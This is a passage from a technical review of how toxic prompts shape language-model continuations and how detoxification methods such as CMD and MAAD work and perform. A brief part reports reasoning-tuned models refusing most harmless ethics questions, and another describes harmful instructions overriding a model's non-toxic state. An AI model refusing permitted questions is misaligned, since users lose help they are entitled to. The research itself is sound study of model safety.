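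After tuning, the correlation between prompt and continuation toxicity was weakest for the most toxic prompts. In preference-tuned models, it was 0.43 among low-toxicity prompts and 0.16 among high-toxicity ones. In instruction-tuned models, it was 0.32 and 0.18. Jain and colleagues concluded that preference tuning protects models better against highly toxic input.

Part of the drop occurs because a correlation shrinks when the prompts cover a narrower range of scores and the noise stays the same. With evenly spread scores and a straight-line relationship, splitting the range in half would reduce a correlation of 0.49 to about 0.27 in both halves, and one of 0.44 to about 0.24. The measured correlations are higher than this for mild prompts and lower for toxic ones, so the narrower range doesn't explain the difference between the halves. Jain and colleagues don't report this split for base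 models, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from tuning.

A low correlation doesn't by itself mean a model is safe, because a model that was equally insulting whatever the prompt would have a correlation near zero. Average toxicity matters too. Base models had a mean toxicity score of 0.281, and both kinds of tuned model scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower.

### From GPT-4 to current open models

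*DecodingTrust* (2023), a test suite for OpenAI's GPT models, shows how much tuning lowered the absolute toxicity figures. It takes 1,200 toxic and 1,200 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and generates 25 continuations for each. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (January 2026), Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu ran the same prompts through seven open models first released between 2022 and 2024. The table gives toxicity probabilities from both papers.

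| Model | Kind | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | Base | 100% | 31% | *DecodingTrust* |
| GPT-3.5 | Tuned | 32% | 1.2% | *DecodingTrust* |
| GPT-4 | Tuned | 31% | 0.3% | *DecodingTrust* |
| Bloom 7B | Base | 96% | 10% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemma 7B | Base | 98% | 21% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 99% | 20% | Zhang and colleagues |
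| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tuned | 63% | 2.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 99.5% | 22% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Tuned | 79% | 4.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Mistral 8x7B | Not stated | 87% | 5.9% | Zhang and colleagues |

The figures near 100% are partly due to the choice of prompts. The toxic prompts are the ones that RealToxicityPrompts flags as "challenging", meaning they are especially likely to draw toxic text from models. In their 2020 test, Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led every model to produce at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more, and the flagged set is probably much the same. Other base models are trained on similar web text, so they could be expected to produce toxic text from these prompts too. A random sample of toxic prompts would give lower figures.

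Zhang and colleagues describe toxicity probability as an average score, but their percentages are presumably shares of prompts, as in the standard metric, because an average of 99.5% is impossible for a model whose *highest* scores average 0.86. Their figure of 31% for GPT-3 after non-toxic prompts is well below the 50% measured in 2020, although the continuations were longer. The classifier was retrained in between, which likely explains the difference and is another reason not to compare results across the years.

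Comparisons within one study are safer, and they show that tuning reduced toxicity after both toxic and non-toxic prompts, but proportionally far more after non-toxic ones. Before tuning, Llama 3.1's toxicity probability was about five times as high after toxic prompts as after non-toxic ones. After tuning, it was 24 times as high. For Mistral 7B, the ratio rose from about 5 to 17. Some of this is a ceiling effect, because the base models' toxicity probability could not exceed 100%. Still, a tuned model's remaining toxicity is concentrated after toxic prompts. This is compatible with the lower correlations that Jain and colleagues found, since a model that replies mildly to most toxic prompts will have a low correlation even if nearly all of its few toxic replies follow such prompts.

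Training a model to reason can undo some of the improvement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) compared open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with the instruction-tuned models they came from, using the same 1,200 toxic prompts. Expected toxicity was 17.7% for the original models, 41.9% for models further trained on written-out reasoning, 31.4% for models trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and 20.3% for models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. An instruction forbidding toxic content lowered expected toxicity to 13.5% for the original models, but only to 40.9% for those trained on written-out reasoning.

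That group also refused to answer most harmless questions about ethics and got almost none of the factual questions right, so the extra training may have damaged these models more generally. Kini and colleagues used no harmless prompts in the toxicity test, so the increase could mean that the models follow toxic prompts more closely or that they are more toxic whatever the prompt.

Reasoning models also complicate the study of accumulation, because their reasoning text becomes part of the answer's prefix. If a model copies a toxic phrase from the prompt into its reasoning, the phrase could influence the answer a second time. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results don't show whether this happens.

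Other stress tests confirm that ordinary instruction-tuned models still produce toxic text. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports toxic ratios of 34% to 40% for three Llama 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. Because the test was designed as a stress test, these rates don't describe everyday use. All the 2026 measurements come from fairly small open models, and the results for GPT-2, GPT-3, Gopher and GLaM are mainly of historical interest.

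### Topic, register and quoted speech

The prompt-difference model of the previous section also predicts a correlation between the toxicity of prompts and continuations, without any contagion. A toxic prompt indicates what kind of text the model is continuing, and texts of that kind may contain more toxic words throughout, for reasons unrelated to any particular insult.

Shared topic probably explains much of the correlation. Jain and colleagues ran their English prompts through Llama Guard, a safety classifier that assigns unsafe text to categories. Of the roughly 8,300 prompts it marked as unsafe, 94% fell under sexual content and only 4% under violence and hate. Llama Guard has no category for everyday rudeness, so these figures don't cover all the toxic prompts. But a pornographic story with a pornographic continuation adds to the correlation even if neither contains insults. When Zhang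 and colleagues read a selection of highly toxic outputs, they found that the type of toxicity usually carried over from the prompt, while its severity followed no clear pattern.

Register, meaning the level of formality and the habits of a particular setting, works in a similar way. A prompt in the style of an angry forum thread makes swearing likely even if the half the model sees contains none. Quoted speech has the same effect. Among the prompts that made every model in the 2020 test produce highly toxic text, the innocent-looking ones often ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A sentence like "The driver leaned out of the window and yelled" is harmless, and so is a news report that quotes him, but the next words may well score above 0.5. Separating the effect of toxic words from these influences requires the editing experiments discussed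 later.

Non-toxic prompts also account for much of the toxic output. GPT-2's rates, applied to the full dataset, imply that about 37,000 non-toxic prompts and 19,000 toxic ones led to at least one toxic continuation. The non-toxic prompts had a lower rate, but there were three and a half times as many of them, and the imbalance would be greater in ordinary use. A filter that looked only for toxic prompts would have missed about two thirds of the prompts that led GPT-2 to produce toxic text.

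## Whether toxicity rises as the text gets longer

If one insult makes the next more likely, long texts should contain more insults than short ones, and their later parts should be more toxic than their openings. Researchers have compared short and long outputs and found that most toxicity scores fall with length. This is weaker evidence against a simple rise than it seems, because a single score for a long text gives little information about how many insults it contains or where they are.

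### Longer outputs often score lower

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, expected longer answers to be more toxic. They wrote 20 prompts asking for an insult that used a literary device, such as puns, and gave them to the March 2023 version of GPT-4. They ran each prompt with no length specified, with a request for about 100 words, and with a request for about 500. They did the same with the ten prompts that had drawn the most toxic answers in a collection of 52,002 ordinary requests, and with ten random prompts.

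| Prompts | Length requested | Average words | Average toxicity | Highest toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 insult prompts | None | 20 | 0.478 | 0.892 |
| 20 insult prompts | 100 words | 74 | 0.463 | 0.750 |
| 20 insult prompts | 500 words | 528 | 0.382 | 0.674 |
| 10 most toxic prompts | None | 18 | 0.594 | 0.762 |
| 10 most toxic prompts | 100 words | 41 | 0.352 | 0.766 |
| 10 most toxic prompts | 500 words | 246 | 0.444 | 0.911 |
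| 10 random prompts | None | 135 | 0.066 | 0.195 |
| 10 random prompts | 100 words | 93 | 0.119 | 0.360 |
| 10 random prompts | 500 words | 472 | 0.050 | 0.103 |

Toxicity fell steadily with length only for the insult prompts. For the ten most toxic prompts, the average dropped and then partly recovered, and the highest score in the table came from one of the long answers. Each group has only ten prompts, so one or two unusual answers can noticeably shift the average. The figures are therefore decent evidence that toxicity doesn't rise strongly with length, but weak evidence that it generally falls.

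Asking for 500 words also changes the task. A model asked for a put-down of that length using puns probably writes a scene around the joke. The long answer then differs from the short one from the start, so comparing them doesn't show how toxicity changes as a single text grows.

Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data*, studied much shorter texts, of at most 20 tokens, and found that average toxicity fell as the continuations got longer. This held for all three detoxified models they compared on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Their best model generated 13.5 tokens on average and the standard version of the same method generated 17.3, so they wondered whether theirs was less toxic only because its continuations were shorter. It was still less toxic at every length except one token.

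Lahnala and colleagues suggest that the prompts, which are meant to provoke toxic text, have less effect as the model gets further from them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and at least two other explanations fit the same data. A single swearword makes up a third of a three-token continuation but a twentieth of a 20-token one, so it may affect the score of the short text more. The length also depends on when the model stops, and an insult may be a natural way to finish a sentence quickly. Comparing the toxicity of the first five tokens with that of the last five in the same continuations would help to separate these explanations.

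In human-written sentences, toxicity seems to rise toward the end. When Gehman and colleagues cut sentences in half, the first halves had an average toxicity score of 0.29 and the second halves 0.38. *GLaM* (2021) also notes that toxicity in this dataset tends to come late in the sentence. The halves have the same number of words, so length can't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that English sentences often name a person before describing them. A rise over the first 20 tokens of a model's output could likewise come from grammar, without earlier insults making later ones more likely.

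### What a single score can hide

The classifier itself may score longer text as more toxic. *GLM-130B* (2022), which presents a large English and Chinese base model, generated up to 128 tokens per prompt but scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation, because Perspective scores seemed to increase with sentence length. That would have made comparisons unfair between models that split text into tokens differently. The paper gives no figures for the effect, which could come from the classifier or from longer sentences having more room for something offensive.

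In the ChatGPT experiment, Zhang, Shen and colleagues also checked whether length alone lowers the score. They repeated each short answer to the insult prompts 25 times, making it about as long as the 500-word answers, and scored the result. The repeated texts scored slightly higher than the originals. So the classifier doesn't appear to give texts lower scores for being long, and the lower scores of the real 500-word answers must come from their wording.

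It is less clear which part of the wording accounts for the fall from 0.478 to 0.382. If the 501-character limit already applied in 2023, the classifier processed only about the first 80 words of each 500-word answer, and only about four of the 25 copies. The fall would then mean only that long answers open more mildly than short ones, since the other 400 or so words would not have been scored.

Even a classifier that processed every word would have to combine them into one number, and there are several reasonable ways to do that. Suppose a model writes 100 short answers and 100 long ones, with these made-up counts:

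| Measure | 100 answers of 20 words | 100 answers of 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one insult | 50 | 90 |
| Total insults | 60 | 400 |
| Insults per 100 words | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The long answers are worse by the first two measures and much better by the third. A classifier that responded mainly to the worst phrase in a text would tend to score the long answers higher, while one that responded to the share of hostile words would score them lower. The Perspective score doesn't work in either of these ways, but the ChatGPT result shows how much the measures can differ. If the score were proportional to the share of toxic wording, the 500-word answers would have about 20% less toxicity per word than the 20-word answers but 26 times as many words, which makes about 21 times as much toxic wording in total.

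Falling scores therefore don't rule out exposure or contagion. Testing for either in long texts would mean at least scoring pieces of equal length from the beginning, middle and end of each text.

The size of the pieces also matters. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) scores ten documents as a whole, as the average over 2,000-character pieces, and as the average over 5,000-character pieces, and the three methods rank the documents differently. Document 10 is the most toxic by 5,000-character pieces but the third most toxic as a whole, and document 3 is the least toxic by 2,000-character pieces but the third least toxic as a whole. A study of long texts could therefore find that toxicity rises or falls depending on the piece size it uses.

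### How the search for likely text repeats what is there

The best evidence that toxicity reinforces itself during generation comes from experiments that vary how the model picks its tokens. *Leashing the Inner Demons* tested GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and CTRL on 5,000 story prompts, such as a request for a happy story about a dog, and on the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The models generated up to 200 tokens per prompt.

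After the story prompts, toxicity tended to rise when sampling included less likely tokens. With nucleus sampling, toxicity began to rise only at about p = 0.9 for GPT-2 and p = 0.8 for CTRL, which suggests that the toxic words were mostly among the least likely 10% to 20% of the distribution. After the toxic prompts, the trend reversed, presumably because toxic words were now among the likeliest. Restricting sampling to likely tokens is therefore a poor way to prevent toxicity when the prefix is already toxic. With top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, GPT-2's average toxicity after toxic prompts was 0.49 at k = 10 and 0.47 at k = 40.

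The same experiments are also said to show that GPT-2 amplifies the toxicity of its training data. Texts from that data, cut to the same maximum length, had an average toxicity of 0.133, while the model's stories averaged about 0.21 under top-k sampling. The proposed explanation is that GPT-2 spreads its probability more evenly over words than the training data does, so random sampling draws rare toxic words too often. However, stories and web pages cover different subjects, and fiction may well contain more insults whether a person or a model writes it. The proposed mechanism also works separately at each step, so it does not require earlier toxic words to make later ones more likely.

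Zhang, Shen and colleagues varied GPT-4's temperature between 0 and 1 and found no clear effect on average toxicity, although high settings made very toxic answers more likely.

Beam search had a stronger effect. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts (the beam), extends each with possible next tokens, and retains only the extensions with the highest overall probability, rather than picking tokens at random. It then outputs the finished text with the highest probability, adjusted for length. After toxic prompts, beam search significantly raised toxicity, and larger beams raised it more. *Leashing the Inner Demons* attributes this to the search favouring likely tokens at each step and reinforcing that preference across steps. However, the experiments scored only finished texts, so they did not measure this reinforcement directly.

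A hypothetical example shows how beam search can favor repetition. Suppose a text already contains the phrase "what a clueless clown", and the model gives each of the four words a probability of 0.8 of coming up again in order. The probability of repeating the whole phrase is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A particular new four-word phrase, at 0.3 per word, has a probability of 0.8%. Random sampling would still produce something new 59% of the time, because there are many possible new phrases and their small probabilities add up. Beam search compares the repeat with each new phrase separately, and the repeat is 50 times as likely as any of them, so beam search nearly always chooses it. The text then contains the phrase twice, which usually makes a third occurrence even more likely.

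A larger beam is better at finding such high-probability texts, which fits the reported effect of beam size. The loops that Arora and colleagues saw when GPT-2 always output the most likely word have the same cause. A polite phrase would repeat just as readily as a toxic one. Chat assistants generally sample their answers, so this kind of reinforcement probably matters less for them than for the 2019 models in these experiments.

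### Finding the point where a text turns toxic

A toxicity score for a finished text doesn't show where the text became toxic. Two methods from 2026 are meant to locate that point, and they can identify different points in the same text.

In *FORGE*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the place where toxic wording appears. Their system generates a continuation by always taking the likeliest token, then scores the toxicity of the first token, the first two tokens, and so on. The onset is the first point at which the score passes 0.1, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.5. The system then takes the five tokens ending at the onset, removes them one at a time, and picks the token whose removal lowers the score most.

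*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) proposes looking for where a toxic ending becomes likely. The method stops the text after each token, samples many continuations, and averages their toxicity. This is close to estimating the prefix risk at every step. A large jump in the average marks a forking point, where one choice of token changed what was likely to follow.

The coach example shows the difference, again with made-up numbers. Here the model continues the prompt with "called the referee a clueless clown".

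| Continuation so far | Toxicity score of these words | Share of sampled endings that are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | – | 3% |
| called | 0.02 | 45% |
| called the | 0.02 | 48% |
| called the referee | 0.03 | 60% |
| called the referee a | 0.05 | 80% |
| called the referee a clueless | 0.55 | 97% |
| called the referee a clueless clown | 0.85 | 100% |

Scoring the text so far places the onset of toxicity at "clueless", where the score first exceeds 0.1. Removing that word brings the score back to 0.05, while removing "called" would hardly change it. Sampling finds the largest jump four tokens earlier, at "called", where the risk rises by 42 percentage points although no offensive word has appeared yet. Deleting the insult therefore requires the scoring result, while finding when the text turned hostile requires sampling.

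Hsu and colleagues tested their method for locating tokens only through the repairs that follow it. After locating a token, the system makes a small change to the model's weights so that a milder token becomes the most likely choice there. It then regenerates the text and undoes the change if the toxicity of the whole text has risen by more than 0.02. In five models of up to 3 billion parameters, these repairs reduced average toxicity by 70% to 94% on 1,886 new prompts about gender and sex. The located tokens were therefore probably useful places to intervene, but showing that they were the right ones would take a comparison with human judgements or with repairs at randomly chosen positions.

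For GPT-2, nine of the 42 training prompts needed repair, and these nine took 16 accepted changes in total. So in at least some cases, removing the earliest toxic token didn't clear up the rest of the text, as it should have if later toxicity depended entirely on the first toxic word. However, the threshold of 0.1 was strict, so some of the later repairs may have dealt with fairly mild wording.

The sampling method is still only a proposal for measuring toxicity. Rios-Sialer's toxicity values, which jump from 0.1 to 0.7 at the forking point, are illustrative. The paper's experiment measured gender in short love stories about a nurse. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about 200 stories from each of five starting points, and three other language models judged them. The nurse was a woman in 73% of the stories when Claude had only the prompt, and in 92% when the story had to begin with "At the altar, the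 nurse and". So a few words with no stated gender can shift what follows, and sampling can detect the shift. However, the judges' figures for the prompt-only stories ranged from 60% to 86%, so the size of the shift depends partly on which model judges the stories.

Doing this after every token would take a lot of compute, since a 40-token answer with 200 samples per token needs 8,000 continuations. Using only 25 samples per token would raise the standard error of an estimated 10% risk from about 2 percentage points to about 6, which is enough to hide small jumps.

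Researchers have also found outputs that diverge at a single token in other kinds of text. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three school maths problems that a small Llama model answered with and without a reduced preference for common words. For each problem, the two answers began identically and then differed at one token. In one problem, the answer with a comma after "There are 4 friends" left out the birthday host, while the answer with "invited" in the same place was correct. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of the token. It remains an open question whether text usually becomes toxic because of one such token or gradually.

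### From tokens to turns

In a conversation, the prefix contains all earlier turns, including the model's own answers, so a toxic answer at the start could affect every later one. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked Zephyr-7B, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, for non-toxic completions of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In each later round, they kept the earlier answers in the prefix, including toxic ones, and told the model to evaluate the toxicity of its last completion and write a less toxic one. Toxicity fell and levelled off by about the sixth of ten rounds.

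Toxic text in the prefix evidently doesn't force a model to produce more of it when the latest instruction is to be less toxic. But every round included an instruction to reduce toxicity, so the experiment can't show what happens without one. Testing that would require a comparison group in which the model simply wrote another completion each round. Toxicity may also have levelled off just because the answers stopped changing much. Liu and colleagues found that the model's possible answers became more alike in meaning over the rounds.

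They also tried instructions that asked for a much more toxic completion in rounds 2, 5 and 8. To track the effect, they trained a simple classifier on labelled comments to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to toxicity. The activations moved in that direction as soon as a harmful instruction appeared, even when all the earlier ones had been benign. One harmful instruction was enough to reverse the model's non-toxic state, so their description of that state as "irreversible" holds only while the instructions stay benign. In this setting, the most recent instruction seems to matter more than the accumulated history, though this conclusion rests on the activations, which are only a proxy for how toxic the replies were.

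## Experiments that clean or change the prompt

Researchers have tested whether toxic words in a prompt cause toxic continuations by editing those words and having the same model continue the edited prompt. The continuations become less toxic. It is harder to say how much of the reduction comes from removing the toxic wording, because each edit also changes other things, and the methods built on these experiments also train the model or rewrite its output.

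### Masking the toxic words

In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran the basic experiment on GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. They used the Perspective API to find the toxic parts of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and replaced them with a placeholder, starting with the most toxic. They varied the size and number of the masked parts to produce prompts at several levels of toxicity, then had the models continue them.

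More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, but toxicity was much lower when the prompts were masked. The same happened when GPT-2 XL was already using a detoxification method such as GeDi or DExperts, which steer the choice of each token. The results appear only in charts, so the size of the effect is hard to state precisely.

Tang and colleagues also measured how similar each continuation was in meaning to its prompt. With the original prompts, the more similar continuations were more toxic. Masking weakened this link and considerably reduced toxicity among the continuations that stayed close to their prompts. They conclude that a model's tendency to follow its context makes it toxic. They acknowledge that part of the link comes from the measure itself. A hostile continuation resembles a hostile prompt because both are hostile, and removing the hostile words from the prompt reduces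 that resemblance.

The experiment also lacks a control for the damage that masking does. According to Gehman and colleagues, the prompts average 11.7 tokens, so masking two tokens removes about a sixth of an average prompt. The placeholder might also make the model treat the prompt as a form or a redacted document. A good control would mask the same number of harmless words. If 60% of the original prompts led to toxic text, 20% did with the toxic words masked, and 50% did with harmless words masked, then damage to the prompt would account for 10 points of the 40-point drop and the toxic words for the other 30. Masking could also understate the effect of toxicity, because "you are a complete" followed by a blank still sounds like an insult.

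Shang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Cure*, made a similar comparison but replaced the toxic words with milder ones. GPT-2 XL's continuations were less toxic after the cleaned prompts, though here too the results appear only as a chart. Replacing words keeps the prompt fluent but also brings in the style of the editor, in this case ChatGPT, which may have made the prompts more polite or formal in general. Shang and colleagues don't report the matching control, in which ChatGPT would reword harmless parts of the same prompts.

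*CausalDetox* (2026) is mainly about changes inside the network, but it also uses a language model to write two paraphrases of each sentence, one toxic and one polite. Because both versions are rewrites, they differ mainly in toxicity. Using such pairs as prompts would test the effect of toxic wording more fairly than comparing an original prompt with an edited one.

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) identifies which words in a prompt affect toxicity by masking words until the toxicity score of a Llama or OLMo model's output crosses a threshold of 0.05. About a dozen words appeared in the explanations for several prompts, but most words appeared in the explanation for only one. Which words matter therefore seems to depend largely on the prompt, although a search over many possible maskings may also pick out some words by chance.

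### How CMD trains a model to clean its own prompt

Context-aware Model self-Detoxification (CMD) trains a model to clean a toxic prompt before continuing it, which the models did poorly without training. Given four worked examples, GPT-2 XL found 3.8% of the toxic segments that Perspective had marked, Llama 2 7B 12.5% and Mistral 7B 13.1%. When Tang and colleagues asked the models to rewrite toxic prompts, the rewritten prompts still had an average toxicity of 0.49 to 0.63, compared with 0.18 when Perspective located the segments.

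Newer models seem to be better at rewriting. In one test in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, an instruction-tuned model rewrote 6,000 prompts, and the most toxic rewrite scored only 0.399. However, a framework guided the rewriting, and the test didn't measure whether the model could identify the toxic words.

Because their models could not do the job, Tang and colleagues used other tools to build the training data:

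1. A classifier scores every two-token segment of a prompt and marks those that score 0.3 or more. It combines a judgement of the whole text with a score for each segment, and it learned from 10,000 online comments that Perspective had scored.
2. A placeholder replaces each marked segment. GENIUS, a model that expands fragments into full text, then fills the gaps with safe wording close to the original meaning. If the result is still toxic or has drifted too far, the system tries again, up to five times, and then discards the example.
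3. The model being trained continues the cleaned prompt several times. Perspective scores these candidates, and the least toxic one becomes the target. Toxic candidates become negative examples.
4. A template joins the original prompt, the masked version, the cleaned version and the target continuation into one text. For a harmless prompt, the text notes that the prompt is safe and goes straight to the continuation.

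The model then trains on 15,000 of these texts, 10,000 with toxic prompts and 5,000 with harmless ones. Only a small set of added weights changes, about 2.5 million for GPT-2 XL. The loss, which training tries to minimise, has two parts:

L = L_CE + α × L_CL

L_CL = −log [ exp(cos(h, h₊)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(h, hᵢ)/τ) ]

L_CE is the usual penalty for predicting the training text badly. L_CL is a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for producing text that resembles the good example more than the bad ones. The vector h represents the model's output, h₊ represents the least toxic candidate, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. α controls the weight of the contrastive loss and τ controls its sharpness, and both equal 1.

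For example, suppose there are five candidates. If the output has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the least toxic one and 0.3 with each of the others, the contrastive loss is 1.16. If the similarity is 0.3 with the least toxic one and 0.9 with each of the others, the loss is 2.11. Tang and colleagues included this part of the loss because a clean prompt can still lead to toxic text, and they found that the outputs were significantly less toxic with it than without it.

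A model trained with CMD writes masked and cleaned versions of the prompt after the original and then continues the text, so the toxic words are still in the prefix. CMD's success therefore shows that a model can learn to follow the clean version even when the prefix also contains the toxic one.

### What CMD achieved

Tang and colleagues compared CMD with other methods on GPT-2 XL, using the standard RealToxicityPrompts test. The other methods included SGEAT, which trains the model on low-toxicity text, and Toxification Reversal, which changes the model's internal activations.

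| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 80.5% | 25.6% | 41 |
| DExperts | 56.1% | 12.6% | 66 |
| GeDi | 3.5% | 5.3% | 200 |
| Toxification Reversal | 62.5% | 12.2% | 46 |
| SGEAT | 68.0% | 17.2% | 33 |
| CMD | 17.0% | 4.2% | 30 |

GeDi had the lowest toxicity after toxic prompts, but its perplexity of 200 suggests that much of its text was barely readable. People found CMD's text more coherent than GeDi's in 74% of cases and less coherent in 7%. People also preferred CMD to DExperts, clearly on coherence (43% to 11%) but only narrowly on consistency with the prompt (37% to 34%).

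GeDi's 3.5% is also doubtful. The same table gives GeDi an expected maximum toxicity of 0.64 after toxic prompts. If only 3.5% of prompts produced a score of 0.5 or more, that average could not exceed about 0.52. Either at least one figure is wrong, or the two measures came from different outputs.

The test set is described as having 9,000 toxic and 1,000 safe prompts, but the combined averages fit only if those proportions are reversed. The percentages also look as if they were calculated from 200 toxic and 1,800 non-toxic prompts. Even with only 200 toxic prompts, a fall from 80.5% to 17% is far too large to be due to chance.

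CMD also reduced the probability of toxic output after toxic prompts in the other models, from 93% to 9% for Flan-T5-XL, from 74.5% to 9.5% for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, from 79% to 6% for Llama 2 7B, and from 84.5% to 7.5% for Llama 2 13B.

### How much of the gain comes from a clean prompt

CMD both cleans the prompt and trains the model to avoid toxic continuations, so its overall result doesn't show how much each contributes. Non-toxic prompts contain little or nothing to clean, yet toxicity probability after them fell from 25.6% to 4.2%. Nearly all of that improvement must come from training.

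Tang and colleagues also tested two pipelines that clean the prompt with separate tools and then have a model without CMD's training continue it. One masks the toxic segments and fills the gaps, and the other paraphrases the whole prompt.

| Measurement | CMD | Mask and fill | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of cleaned prompt to original | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Toxicity of cleaned prompt | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
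| Expected maximum toxicity of continuations | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Toxicity probability as given | 0.32% | 2.89% | 1.20% |

The toxicity probabilities in the last row are much lower than those in the main results, where CMD scored 5.5% over all prompts. The lower figures are probably shares of individual continuations rather than shares of prompts.

The cleaned prompts were about equally mild in all three cases, but the continuations were much more toxic without CMD's training. Cleaning may still have helped. The figures seem to cover the mixed test set, in which only about one prompt in ten was toxic, so even perfect cleaning could not have lowered average toxicity by much.

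The mask-and-fill results allow a rough estimate of how much of CMD's reduction in toxicity after toxic prompts could come from cleaning the prompt alone. On its own, GPT-2 XL had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.70 after toxic prompts and 0.37 after non-toxic ones. If mask and fill left the non-toxic figure unchanged, the pipeline's average of 0.38 across all prompts implies about 0.47 after cleaned toxic prompts. CMD reduced toxicity after toxic prompts to 0.26. Cleaning alone would then account for about half of CMD's reduction from 0.70, but rounding in the published figures allows anything from about 30% to 74%.

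Milder continuations of toxic prompts alone can't explain the paraphrasing pipeline's low average of 0.32, so the pipeline must also have reduced toxicity after non-toxic prompts. Rewriting a prompt seems to make the continuation milder even when the classifier detects little toxicity in the prompt. The paraphrasing may have removed hostility that the classifier misses, or just made the prompts blander. In either case, an experiment that rewrites toxic prompts without also rewriting harmless ones probably overstates the effect of the toxic words.

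### How MAAD works

Model-Agnostic Adaptive Detoxification (MAAD), a method by Shang and colleagues, builds training data from cleaned prompts, as CMD does. But MAAD trains a separate small model that can be attached to different language models.

Making the data starts with a search for toxic segments. A sliding window takes every run of one, two or three tokens, which gives 12 + 11 + 10 = 33 segments for a 12-token prompt. A classifier g, trained on online comments that Jigsaw published, rates each segment s, and the function σ turns the rating into a score between 0 and 1:

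F(s) = σ(g(s))

The method marks the segments that score above the average for that prompt:

toxic segments = { s : F(s) > α }, where α is the mean of F over all segments

The equations give this rule, but the accompanying text also describes comparing gradient norms, which measure how strongly the score responds to small changes in a segment. Because the threshold is an average, some segment nearly always exceeds it whichever quantity the method uses, even in a harmless prompt. The method therefore needs a separate check for safe prompts, and the paper's diagram shows a safe prompt passing through unchanged.

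ChatGPT then rewrites the marked segments. The cleaned prompt x̃ must have a toxicity F(x̃) of at most 0.2 and a similarity in meaning to the original prompt x, sim(x̃, x), of at least 0.8. The language model continues both prompts, so each training example contains the original prompt x, its response y, the cleaned prompt x̃ and its response ỹ.

The Detoxifier, a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, learns from these examples to turn the original response into the clean one. If π is the language model and μ is the Detoxifier, the probability that the combined system writes ỹ is, in slightly simplified notation,

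π′(ỹ | x) = Σ μ(ỹ | x, y) × π(y | x), summed over all possible responses y.

No single term can exceed the whole sum, so taking negative logarithms gives

−log π′(ỹ | x) ≤ −log μ(ỹ | x, y) − log π(y | x).

The last term doesn't depend on the Detoxifier, so training only has to minimise −log μ(ỹ | x, y), averaged over the examples. This requires no access to the language model's weights, so the method also works with closed models. Training begins with a warm-up on examples whose target is the original response, which teaches the Detoxifier to leave good text alone. A warm-up share of 20% gave the best balance between detoxification and quality.

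At each step of writing, a cutoff rule removes unlikely tokens. It keeps a token only if its probability is at least a tenth of the likeliest token's:

keep w if P(w | text so far) ≥ 0.1 × p_max

If the most likely token has a probability of 0.8, the cutoff is 0.08 and few other tokens remain possible, but many remain if its probability is 0.05, because the cutoff is then 0.005.

In these equations, the language model responds to the uncleaned prompt, and the Detoxifier then rewrites the response. The clean prompts mainly serve to create the training examples. MAAD is therefore a weaker test of prompt cleaning than its description as a prefix-guided method suggests.

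### What MAAD achieved

Shang and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and 5,000 highly toxic ones. The table gives toxicity probabilities before and after adding MAAD.

| Model | Random prompts, before | Random prompts, after | Most toxic prompts, before | Most toxic prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.584 | 0.071 | 0.921 | 0.243 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.594 | 0.059 | 0.961 | 0.262 |
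| OPT 6.7B | 0.688 | 0.069 | 0.981 | 0.251 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.621 | 0.064 | 0.972 | 0.254 |

For davinci-002, a closed GPT-3 model, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.172 on the random prompts and from 0.681 to 0.375 on the most toxic ones.

The figures after adding MAAD are nearly the same for all four open models, even though OPT was clearly more toxic than GPT-2 XL initially. One would expect this if the toxicity of the final text depended mostly on the Detoxifier that generated it.

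The paper's text reports that expected maximum toxicity was 12.64% lower and toxicity probability 44.09% lower than with DESTEIN, the strongest earlier method on GPT-2 XL. These figures follow a remark about the most toxic prompts, but they match the results for random prompts, where expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.269 to 0.235 and toxicity probability from 0.127 to 0.071. For the most toxic prompts, the reductions work out to 22.5% and 36.6%.

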